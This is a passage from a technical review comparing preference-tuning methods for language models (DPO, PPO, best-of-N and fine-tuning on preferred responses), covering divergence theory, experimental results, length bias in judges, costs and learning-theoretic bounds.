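A large language model can represent almost any distribution over four responses, so both divergences would eventually lead it to the same target. Tajwar and colleagues therefore compare the speed of training. In one step of size $\eta$, the logit of response $i$ changes by

$$\eta\,(q_i-p_i)\quad\text{(forward)},\qquad \eta\,p_i\Big[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]\quad\text{(reverse)}.$$

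Take the same target, and a model that already gives one of the good responses fairly often. With $\eta=1$, the changes are as follows.

| Response | Target | Model | Logit change, forward | Logit change, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (good) | 0.48 | 0.30 | +0.18 | +0.68 |
| Second (bad) | 0.02 | 0.39 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| Third (bad) | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Fourth (good) | 0.48 | 0.01 | +0.47 | +0.06 |

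After this step, the model gives a good response 43% of the time with the forward update and 56% with the reverse update, up from 31% before the step. The reverse update improves the model faster because it concentrates probability on the good response that the model already gives more often, while the rare good response loses a little probability.

#### Does this account for the results?

If only the fourth response is good, the forward update is faster instead. With a target of 0.94 for that response and 0.02 for each of the others, the forward update raises its logit by 0.93 and the reverse update by only 0.07. The reverse update is slow because it is proportional to the model's current probability of the response. In the experiments, however, on-policy sampling and negative gradients helped most when good responses were rare, so the direction of the divergence can't explain the results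 by itself. The theorem that reverse KL moves probability more aggressively assumes that the model already gives the responses a reasonable probability.

The target seems to matter more. A forward update towards $\pi^*$ would need samples from $\pi^*$, which developers do not have. Preferred-only fine-tuning instead uses samples in which each response is at most twice as likely as under the reference model. PPO and on-policy DPO can also reach a rare response gradually. The bandit problem suits this because a response with one token near 70 already scores better than one with none.

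The two terms can also mislead outside this setting. Lambert notes that the usual intuition assumes a model with a single mode. A pretrained language model has many, and fitting it to new data with the forward divergence can take probability away from old abilities, while the reverse divergence can shift one mode and leave the others unchanged. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. When two responses are equally good, a model that always gives the first gets the same average reward as one that alternates, so maximising reward does nothing to preserve the second.

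### When the simple methods suffice

The results are easier to predict if we know how common good responses are. Suppose good responses have a total probability $g$ under the reference model and are always preferred to the rest. Perfect preferred-only fine-tuning then gives a good response with probability $1-(1-g)^2$, and training on the best of ten with probability $1-(1-g)^{10}$. If good responses make up 80% of the reference model's output, preferred-only fine-tuning raises this to 96%, so DPO or PPO can add little. At 10%, it reaches only 19%, while training on the best of ten reaches 65%. At 0.1%, the two methods reach 0.2% and 1%.

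Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses is enough when good responses are already likely under the reference model. Training on best-of-N outputs extends this to cases where good responses are less likely, but requires more samples. Chaudhry (2026) found the same pattern when comparing one-off fine-tuning with GRPO: nearly all of GRPO's lead came from problems the original model rarely solved.

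On-policy methods can also fail when good responses are too rare, because a model can't reinforce a response it never samples. If it also samples no partial successes that earn a higher reward, fresh samples won't help. Zhao and colleagues note that data from another source can show the model behaviour it doesn't yet produce reliably. Imitating a stronger model is therefore sometimes better when good responses are very rare.

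### Online and offline training at equal divergence

If on-policy sampling helps for the reasons above, it should still help when the rest of the training is the same. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by running IPO on fixed pairs (offline) and on fresh samples from the current model (online). An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the true preferences and relabelled four public datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. The offline runs trained directly on those labels, while the online runs used a smaller preference model trained on the same labels.

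Online training won more comparisons at the same KL divergence and had a higher peak on all four datasets. The lead was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, which makes the result more convincing. They did not equalise computation, and online training needs more.

To find the cause, they first tried saving every response from an online run, shuffling the order, and training offline on the result. Although the data was the same, this barely improved offline training except on the chat dataset. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Training therefore seems to require responses that are roughly typical of the model at the time of each update.

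Offline IPO improved only slightly on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the final online model, even though that model was very good. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Geng and colleagues found a similar result with Tülu, where DPO on pairs of very strong responses made the model worse.

Tang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with preferred-only fine-tuning, which they call the best-of-2 loss. Online training was again better, except on the chat dataset, where the offline version was as good or slightly better. So fresh samples can help without any negative gradient. But this time, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The results of preferred-only fine-tuning depended on which responses the data contained, whereas for IPO the order also mattered. One possible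 reason is that penalising a response does the most unintended harm when the current model rarely gives it, as the squeezing calculation showed.

Models trained with offline IPO identified the preferred response in the stored pairs 60–70% of the time, compared with around 50% for online IPO. But they wrote worse responses, and among the offline runs, accuracy hardly predicted the win rate. Using models with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it.

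#### Why a detour through a reward model can help

The advantage of online training is puzzling, because the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO and can't add information to them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online training and DPO lead to the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same reward functions, but both kinds of training must also reach their optimum.

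Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference in practice to the fact that, in many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than producing one. The pairs may therefore be enough to learn a simple and accurate reward model but not enough to learn a good language model directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward. In summarisation experiments with Pythia models, they found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested, such as better regularisation towards the reference model, though they do not rule those out.

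The length tasks only partly fit this account. "Shorter is better" is about as simple as a reward can be, and on-policy DPO exploited it fully. PPO also used a reward model, but on average it did no better than offline DPO. A simple reward may be necessary for the advantage, but it isn't enough if the optimisation fails.

### When negative examples help

Swamy and colleagues also prove that if a model is fine-tuned on good responses and penalised for random samples of its own, with a loss that is linear in the log-probabilities, the average update is the same as for supervised fine-tuning alone. A negative gradient adds information only if the penalised responses are worse than the model's typical ones, or if the loss weights them unequally.

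*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) compared GRPO on mathematics problems with a version that ignored below-average responses. For some questions, the negative gradient from those responses made the probability of correct responses rise less or even fall. In examples from a half-billion-parameter model, the incorrect responses to such questions were partly right, so penalising every token also penalised useful steps. Adjusting the penalty for each token improved performance.

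The role of negative examples also depends on the method. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that in PPO and GRPO, negative examples consistently push the model in the opposite direction from positive ones, which probably keeps it exploring other responses. In DPO, they at first restrain the model and later help determine the final model's behavior, including on responses unlike those in the data. The paper therefore proposes adjusting the strength of negative examples during training.

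Adding more negative examples can also harm training. In a recommendation task where DPO contrasts one preferred item with many rejected ones, *DynamicPO* (2026) attributes a collapse in training to the rejected items that the model already ranks correctly. Together, these items contribute so much of the gradient that the model learns little from the few it still confuses with the preferred item.

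## Results on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following

Real summaries and answers have no reward function to score them, so researchers ask a judge, often another language model, which of two responses is better. They then report a win rate against a fixed reference, such as a human-written summary. The two best-known comparisons of this kind date from 2023 and used models that are weak by current standards. More recent studies compare fewer methods, but some test preferred-only fine-tuning and DPO on the same data.

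### Reddit summaries

After the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tested summarisation of Reddit posts. They took GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and trained it further with preferred-only fine-tuning, DPO or PPO. The preference labels came from an earlier project, whose annotators had compared summaries from another, similar model. GPT-4 then compared human-written summaries with those each method produced at several sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities.

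At a temperature of 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result at any temperature. Best-of-N's highest win rate was below DPO's, and preferred-only fine-tuning did not improve significantly on the starting model. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less.

The weak result for preferred-only fine-tuning is unsurprising, because even with ideal pairs from the starting model, its win rate over that model could not have exceeded 66.7%.

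Rafailov and colleagues also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles. At a temperature of 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. They did not include the simple methods in this test.

### Anthropic's dialogue data

In the dialogue task, the models answered single queries from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues. No suitable starting model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses. They used this model as the preferred-only baseline, as the source of samples for best-of-N, and as the starting point for DPO. The experiment shows what DPO adds after preferred-only fine-tuning, rather than how the two compare as alternatives. DPO also got a second round of training on the same pairs, which the baseline did not.

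In this task, each method's responses were compared with the preferred responses in the test set. A model that imitated the preferred responses perfectly would win 50% of the time, because both sets of responses would come from the same distribution. The target for fine-tuning only on preferred responses is therefore a 50% win rate, though a lower sampling temperature might raise it. DPO was the only computationally efficient method in the comparison to win more than half the time. Best-of-128 performed about as well as DPO.

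PPO is effectively missing from the dialogue results. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the original Pythia-2.8B. They treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, since both optimise a reward model's score.

#### The plateau at 64 to 128 samples

On both tasks, the win rate of best-of-N levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 samples, in tests with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128. We should expect a plateau even with a perfect scorer, because going from 64 samples to 128 would raise the win rate over the model's own single responses only from 98.5% to 99.2%. The plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model had reached its limit. The tests stopped at 128 samples, so they don't rule out over-optimisation at a larger N.

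### Checking GPT-4 against people

These results depend on GPT-4's judgement, so Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the Reddit summaries. They compared three models with PPO at a temperature of 0. They also tried two prompts for GPT-4. In one they asked only which summary covered the important points better, and in the other they also asked for concision.

| Model compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, basic prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
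|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised starting model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 86% of individual comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65% for DPO and 87% for PPO at temperature 1). That is enough to detect large differences between models, but GPT-4 is less reliable for small ones, because it favours PPO over DPO with the basic prompt and DPO over PPO with the concise one. The main results use the concise prompt, which is reasonable because people also preferred DPO.

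The middle row is the most relevant to the simple methods. The starting model fell 18 points short of an even result against PPO when GPT-4 judged with the concise prompt, but only 7 points short when people judged. Preferred-only fine-tuning barely differed from the starting model in the GPT-4 evaluation, so people might also have rated it closer to PPO than GPT-4 did. The study did not test this, and its human result for the starting model is based on only 122 responses.

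### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared more methods on general instructions, using both people and simulated annotators. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers, sampled two responses from it for each of 10,000 other instructions, and collected a preference for each pair. The simulated preferences came from 13 annotators, made by giving various prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. They flipped 25% of the simulated training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

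They then measured win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. The table's simulated column covers models trained on simulated preferences and judged by simulated annotators (without the flips). The human column covers models trained on human preferences and judged by people.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% ± 1.8 | 55.1% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 46.8% ± 1.7 | not measured |
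| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% ± 1.7 | 50.7% ± 1.8 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% ± 1.7 | 45.7% ± 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% ± 1.7 | 40.7% ± 1.7 |
| Starting model | 36.7% ± 1.7 | 44.3% ± 1.7 |
| Preferred-only fine-tuning (Binary FeedME) | 36.6% ± 1.7 | 37.9% ± 1.7 |

Preferred-only fine-tuning did not help in the simulation and made the model worse with human preferences. In theory, it should give a small gain, because both responses in each pair came from the starting model. But flipping a quarter of the labels halves that gain, so even a perfectly trained model could win at most 58.3% of comparisons with its starting model. Imperfect training could easily erase the remaining gain, but this does not explain why the win rate with human preferences fell by more than six points.

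Expert iteration, here one round of fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs, recovered only part of best-of-N's advantage. Dubois and colleagues take this as a sign that transferring the benefit of best-of-N into a model's weights is not straightforward. Expert iteration and PPO used 20,000 additional unlabelled instructions that preferred-only fine-tuning and DPO did not, yet DPO matched PPO in the simulation.

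#### How well the two rankings agree

The four preference methods with human scores rank in the same order in both columns. Across all the systems tested, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. This includes GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which differ so much in quality that any reasonable judge would rank them correctly. Among only the systems the team trained, the correlation was 0.94.

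The simulation and human evaluation agree more closely on the order of the models than on the sizes of the differences. PPO's lead over best-of-1024 is 1.8 points in the simulation, which is within the margin of error, and 4.4 points in the human evaluation. The order also differs for the starting model and the one trained on 52,000 examples.

The noise in the simulated labels also affected the ranking. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the 13 annotators with a single, more consistent GPT-4 prompt and flipped no labels, best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. With noisy or human labels, best-of-N over-optimised and worked best with about 16 samples. It is somewhat unclear how many samples were used for the human result for best-of-N, because another table in the paper gives essentially the same win rate, 51%, for best-of-16.

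### Two kinds of supervised fine-tuning

Papers often report a result labelled SFT (supervised fine-tuning). This is often the starting model, trained on different data, but readers can easily mistake it for preferred-only fine-tuning.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) took a Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, and applied DPO and three related methods using UltraFeedback's preference pairs. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 60.9 before DPO and 59.9 after it. The paper concludes that "SFT is still enough" for this kind of task. The result supports stopping after UltraChat, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's preferred responses would compare. In dialogue, DPO did poorly when they applied it directly to the pretrained model, so supervised fine-tuning there was closer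 to a prerequisite for DPO than an alternative to it.

*When Data is the Algorithm* also starts by training two models on Tülu's supervised data, to compare preference datasets from a common starting point. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) use UltraFeedback for both stages, with a third of it for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. This split prevents overlap between the stages, but supervised fine-tuning uses only half as many examples as the DPO stage.

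A fair test of whether rejected responses help compares two copies of the same starting model, one trained on only the preferred responses and the other on those same responses paired with the rejected ones.

### Recent comparisons on the same preferred responses

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 ran this test on pairs of responses from a large and a small Qwen model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised fine-tuning on the large model's responses lowered the score on every evaluation task, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and coding. The developers suspect that the large model's responses were weaker than the data their model had already learned from, so that imitating them made it worse.

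*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar result with weaker data. The preferred responses came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The models being trained, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, were larger than both. Preference training scored 2.0 to 10.5 points higher than fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone on every reported measure. Both results are consistent with the delta-learning experiments, in which DPO could improve a model using responses worse than its own.

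#### When DPO behaves like fine-tuning on preferred responses

DPO does not always outperform supervised fine-tuning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) tests DPO with a fixed, high-quality preferred response for each prompt and a rejected response sampled from the model during training. Here, DPO performed much like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so its loss behaves like the linear loss in the proof by Swamy and colleagues. The penalties on the model's own random samples therefore cancel out on average, leaving only the update that preferred-only fine-tuning would make. The two methods diverge once the weights differ between pairs.

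The paper concludes from this and its experiments with stored pairs that the quality of the preferred responses matters most for DPO. That conclusion depends on how developers choose the rejected responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) chose both responses by their reward scores and measured length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates. With the highest-scoring response as the preferred one, the win rate was 43.1% when the rejected response was the lowest-scoring one and 48.1% when it was one scoring two standard deviations below the average. Replacing the preferred response with a slightly lower-scoring one changed the result by less than 0.2 points.

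The first two of these datasets contain the same preferred responses, so preferred-only fine-tuning would treat them as identical. The five-point difference must therefore come from information that this method discards, apart from any random variation between runs.

#### A task with only two answers

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found almost no difference between the methods. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one.

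| Training | Accuracy on the development set |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each result comes from one run, so the order means little. The results are nearly tied because the task has only two possible labels. Let $z$ be the logit of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The supervised loss is then $-\log\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's DPO loss, as printed, omits the reference model, so it reduces to $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, with $\beta=0.2$ in their main runs. The two losses differ only in the factor $\beta$ that scales $z$. Raising the probability of the right answer already lowers that of the wrong one, so a separate penalty is redundant.

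With long responses, by contrast, fine-tuning only on the preferred responses can make both responses in a pair more likely. The result on paraphrases is therefore not a good predictor of results on dialogue, though it is relevant to developers who want to use DPO for classification.

### What open training recipes use

Open recipes generally use supervised fine-tuning on one dataset and then DPO on another. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) describes Tülu 3's preference data as a mix of responses from the model being trained and from other models. The prompts include real conversations, a cleaned version of UltraFeedback and instructions with precise requirements.

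The recommended loss for Tülu is a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Without this division, a long response can build up a large implicit reward from tiny changes in each token's probability. The loss uses $\beta=5$, compared with 0.1 in the original DPO experiments, but after the division this is equivalent to multiplying the total ratio by 0.05 for a response of 100 tokens and by 0.01 for one of 500 tokens.

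*Olmo 3* adds a third training stage, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The developers tried this stage with and without DPO beforehand, and got the best overall results with DPO. In their recipe, DPO is an intermediate step that improves the starting point for reinforcement learning.

Geng and colleagues note that open recipes rely heavily on strong models such as GPT-4o to produce good preferred responses. Such responses may make imitation more effective, but Olmo 3 had already been through extensive supervised training, unlike the pretrained models for which Sharma and colleagues found imitation sufficient. Fine-tuning on preferred responses alone is less likely to improve a model as its earlier supervised training gets better.

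### Judges that favour length

Human and simulated annotators both tend to prefer longer answers and answers that contain lists. In Dubois and colleagues' data, people chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. People chose a response with a list 69% of the time, and simulated annotators 63%. A model can therefore win more comparisons by writing longer answers, even if they are no more accurate.

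Methods that can move further from the starting model can gain more from a preference for longer answers. In the experiments with human preferences, the starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Preferred-only fine-tuning raised this to 371, expert iteration with 16 samples to 458, best-of-16 to 565, and PPO to as much as 683. Apart from preferred-only fine-tuning, the order by length matches the order by human win rate. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trained models improved on more important qualities such as factual accuracy, and they still found invented facts in the longer answers.

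Length can't be the whole explanation, because preferred-only fine-tuning made answers a third longer but lowered the human win rate. PPO's answers were also shorter after 200 steps (496 characters) than after 40. However, a length limit can change a comparison considerably. When Dubois and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, its simulated win rate was 61%, compared with 47% for PPO. Without the limit, and with slightly different simulated annotators, the rates were 89% and 44%.

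The preference for length also affected the Reddit experiment. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues added the request for concision. Some benchmarks now estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. This corrects for length but not for other features of style, such as lists.

Benchmarks with right and wrong answers mostly avoid the problem of judges favouring longer answers. DPO's gains for Olmo 3 were in mathematics and coding, where a longer answer earns no credit unless it is correct. The evidence that DPO beats fine-tuning on only the preferred responses from the same data therefore doesn't depend only on such judges.

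### Unequal tuning

The two 2023 studies rank DPO and PPO differently. Tuning may be part of the reason, though the tasks and models also differed. Rafailov and colleagues, who invented DPO, found it better than PPO. They report that they did not meaningfully tune DPO's $\beta$, though they used 0.5 for summaries instead of their usual 0.1. Dubois and colleagues worked hard on PPO. They normalised its advantage estimates (how much better a response turned out than expected) across the whole batch, started its value network from the reward model, and chose separate KL penalties for simulated and human preferences. Their PPO tied with a DPO run at standard settings.

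Giving DPO and supervised fine-tuning the same settings does not ensure a fair comparison, because DPO usually needs a much lower learning rate. Feng and Pilanci put the difference at about a factor of ten, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* uses rates 40 to 67 times lower for DPO. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* uses identical settings for preferred-only fine-tuning and preference training and presents this as the fair choice. But a shared learning rate may suit only one method, so some of the reported gap could come from poor settings for the supervised runs.

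A better approach is to search separately for each method's best settings. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did so for models that answer questions about medical images, where the preferred responses matched the supervised data. The selected learning rate was 20 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. At DPO's rate, the supervised model's validation score was the same, 0.45, after one, two and three passes through the data.

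It also matters which prompts researchers use to choose the settings. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* selects settings for DPO and PPO on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and evaluates on AlpacaEval only afterwards. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a baseline that adds a supervised term for the preferred response to the DPO loss, and picks the weight of that term by its AlpacaEval score, which gives the baseline a slight advantage on that benchmark. The best weight was 0.03. At 0.5, the largest weight tried, the supervised and DPO terms were about equal at the start of training, so at 0.03 the supervised term started at only about 6% of the size of the DPO term.

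Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, different schedules for the strength of the negative examples gave AlpacaEval scores between 83.6% and 87.9% for one small Qwen model, and between 69.5% and 77.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's eight-point range is twice DPO's lead over PPO on the Reddit summaries.

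## How much data and computation each method needs

Adapting a model to preferences can require preference labels, sampled responses, computation for training, and computation for each answer served to users. All five methods can use the same labels. Beyond those labels, preferred-only fine-tuning, unlikelihood training and DPO need only computation for training, and each answer takes no more computation than one from the original model. PPO also needs fresh responses throughout training. Best-of-N sampling needs a trained reward model and then N responses for every answer served.

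For a small model and human labellers, the labels are by far the largest of these costs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a price of 67 cents per human comparison, or about 40,000 dollars for 60,000 pairs. The researchers used GPT-4o to label their own pairs for 0.11 cents each, and at that rate 60,000 pairs would cost 66 dollars. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths examples took them about an hour on a processor that rents for 1.75 dollars an hour, so one run on 60,000 short examples might cost around 10 dollars. They trained only a small set of added weights, which is cheaper than training the whole model. Labels can also be free, as when the developers of Olmo 3 counted the larger model's response as the preferred one.

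### A theory of fine-tuning and best-of-N

Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025) compare how well supervised fine-tuning and best-of-N use the same number of training examples in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*. They study a simplified task in which every response is a string of $T$ bits. A deterministic predictor reads the prompt and the bits so far and outputs the next bit. Developers choose a predictor from a fixed class, and a hidden target predictor defines the correct response. One version of the reward requires the whole string to match the target's. The other, the end-token reward, checks only the last bit, as a grader might check only the final answer to a maths problem.

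For supervised fine-tuning, the training set contains $n$ prompts, each with a good response, and developers pick the predictor that makes the fewest next-bit errors. For best-of-N, it contains $n$ prompts, each with one base-model response marked right or wrong. Developers fit a reward model to these marks and use it to choose among N new samples. The reward model comes from the same class as the predictors, since any predictor can serve as a reward model by approving the responses that agree with its own. Somerstep and colleagues also assume that the base model answers every prompt correctly with probability at least $\alpha$.

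The supervised data here is much better than the preferred responses in preference pairs, because every training response earns the full reward, whereas a preferred response only has to be better than one other. The guarantees below therefore don't apply to fine-tuning on preferred responses alone, where performance has a limit that more data cannot raise. The best-of-N data also differs from preference pairs, because a right-or-wrong label gives more information than a comparison between two responses that may both be wrong.

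#### When the class contains the target

Suppose the class contains the target and the supervised responses are exactly the target's outputs. Up to constants, the chance of a wrong answer under the end-token reward is then at most

$$\frac{d\log T}{n}\ \text{ (fine-tuning)},\qquad \frac{d\,T\log n}{n\,\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \text{ (best-of-N)},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class can fit. Going from 500 to 1,000 bits doubles the bound for best-of-N but raises the one for fine-tuning by only 11%.

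Fine-tuning does better because each training response shows every step between the prompt and the final bit. A mark shows only whether the final bit was right, and that bit can depend on the prompt in a much more complicated way than any single step. Somerstep and colleagues prove that best-of-N's dependence on length is sometimes unavoidable by constructing problems with $\alpha=1/2$ where, given fewer than $dT/2$ examples, best-of-N has at least a 1-in-16 chance of an error rate of 1/256 or more. If the reward checks the whole string instead, the bound for best-of-N also grows only with $\log T$.

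The best-of-N result comes from a simpler bound on the error,

$$2N\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)^N,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the base model's responses that the reward model misjudges. As in the analysis by Huang and colleagues, a larger N raises the first term and lowers the second. Somerstep and colleagues choose N so that the second term equals $1/n$. With 10,000 examples, that takes about 13 samples if the base model is right half the time and about 916 if it is right 1% of the time.

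#### When the class does not contain the target

If no predictor in the class matches the target, fine-tuning can fail completely, even with perfect training responses. In the example from the proof, the only prompt is 01 and the correct response is all zeros. The class has two predictors. One outputs 1 if the string so far has at least as many ones as zeros, and 0 otherwise. The other outputs 1 if the string contains exactly one 1, and 0 if it contains more.

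| Predictor | Errors on each training response | Response it generates | Last bit correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares ones with zeros | 1 | 1111… | No |
| Counts ones | T | 1000… | Yes |

Fine-tuning always selects the predictor that compares the number of ones with the number of zeros, because it makes only one error when given the correct earlier bits. When it continues its own output, that error shifts the count towards ones and makes every later bit wrong too. More data doesn't help, because the training loss is never measured on text that contains the predictor's own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is a known side effect of teacher forcing, the usual practice of training a model to continue correct text.

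Best-of-N avoids the problem here. The predictor that counts ones ends with the right bit, so the reward model based on it is correct, and one marked response is enough to identify it. In general, though, the class may contain no accurate reward model. If the best one is wrong on 1% of responses and $\alpha$ is one half, the theory guarantees only that the error is at most roughly 8% with unlimited data, ignoring constants, and this guarantee weakens as the best reward model gets worse.

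#### When good responses vary

Fine-tuning can also need more data when the class contains the target but the training responses are random. Suppose only the last bit of a response matters and should be 0, and all the earlier bits in the training responses are coin flips. The right predictor always outputs 0, while the wrong ones copy bits from the prompt. With 100-bit responses, the right predictor makes 49.5 errors per response on average and each wrong one makes 50. This half-error difference is hard to detect because the error count for a single response typically varies by about five.

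Somerstep and colleagues prove that fine-tuning has at least a 25% chance of choosing a wrong predictor when it has fewer than $\tfrac12T\log|\mathcal F|$ examples, where $T$ is the length in bits and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of predictors in the class. The wrong predictor gives the right answer only half the time. For 1,000 predictors and a length of 100 bits, the threshold is about 345 examples. The corresponding bound for best-of-N doesn't depend on length. Fine-tuning does succeed in this setting with enough data, but their upper and lower bounds on how much it needs are far apart.

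This case resembles methods such as RAFT, which train on varied solutions that all reach the right final answer. It may also help explain the 2021 GSM8K experiment that prompted the theory. As the training set grew in that experiment, sampling many solutions and choosing one with a trained verifier began to outperform ordinary fine-tuning. However, the theory can't predict which method will do better on a real task, because its bounds mostly describe worst cases and nobody can check whether a language model's class "contains the target". Somerstep and colleagues expect fine-tuning to become more competitive as models become more expressive, especially on long responses.

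### Dividing a labelling budget

Developers often have to decide how many demonstrations to collect for supervised fine-tuning and how many preference pairs to collect for DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues compared different splits in over 1,000 training runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used training sets of 100 to 20,000 examples on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school-level maths. At each size, they used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for DPO.

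Below about 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone worked best. With more, performance generally improved as the share of preference pairs rose. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. In maths, however, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, particularly in maths. The pretrained model often answered a maths question with a bare number, and DPO on 10,000 pairs did not reliably teach it to work in steps. Using a tenth of the same budget for demonstrations first improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20%. Without demonstrations, the model's answers grew to an average of 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. Raghavendra and colleagues print one answer that repeats the same line five times. Such repetition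 would be expected from the squeezing effect, but a single answer is weak evidence for it.

The relative price of demonstrations and preference pairs has a limited effect on the best way to split a budget between them. GPT-4o wrote a maths demonstration for 0.23 cents, about twice the price of a comparison, and published figures for human work suggest that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated demonstration-to-comparison price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Under most of them, it was better to buy mainly preference pairs after some initial demonstrations, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

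These results do not show how well preferred-only fine-tuning would have done, because the demonstrations were usually not the preferred responses in the pairs. In maths, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, while the responses in the pairs came from a Llama model already fine-tuned on 1,000 of those demonstrations. Even the runs with no demonstrations in their budget therefore relied on 1,000 uncounted ones.

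### Learning from incorrect solutions

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how much data each kind of training saves in mathematics. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, strong models at the time, write new problems with solutions, then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. The error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH benchmark, where $D$ is the number of new problems. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

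Setlur and colleagues then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from a fine-tuned model, and trained the original model on up to four of the correct ones. This worked as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. This seems to be partly because a model learns more easily from text to which it already assigns a high probability. Even with one solution per problem, self-generated solutions led to accuracy more than one percentage point higher than the stronger models' solutions did. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it ended up lowering accuracy. The automatic check covered only the final answer, so some accepted solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps, which the model learned.

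Incorrect solutions helped much more, but only when paired carefully. Standard DPO on correct and incorrect solutions did not improve on supervised fine-tuning. To find where each incorrect solution went wrong, Setlur and colleagues had the model complete it several times from each step and picked the first step with the lowest chance of success. They cut the solution off right after that step and used it as the rejected response, so DPO did not penalise the later steps. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many problems.

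If the power laws above hold over that range, eight times the data removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold saving also applies to the number of problems, not to computation. The method used eight incorrect solutions per problem, so if each has five steps with five completions per step, every problem requires 200 extra completions.

### Choosing which responses to pair

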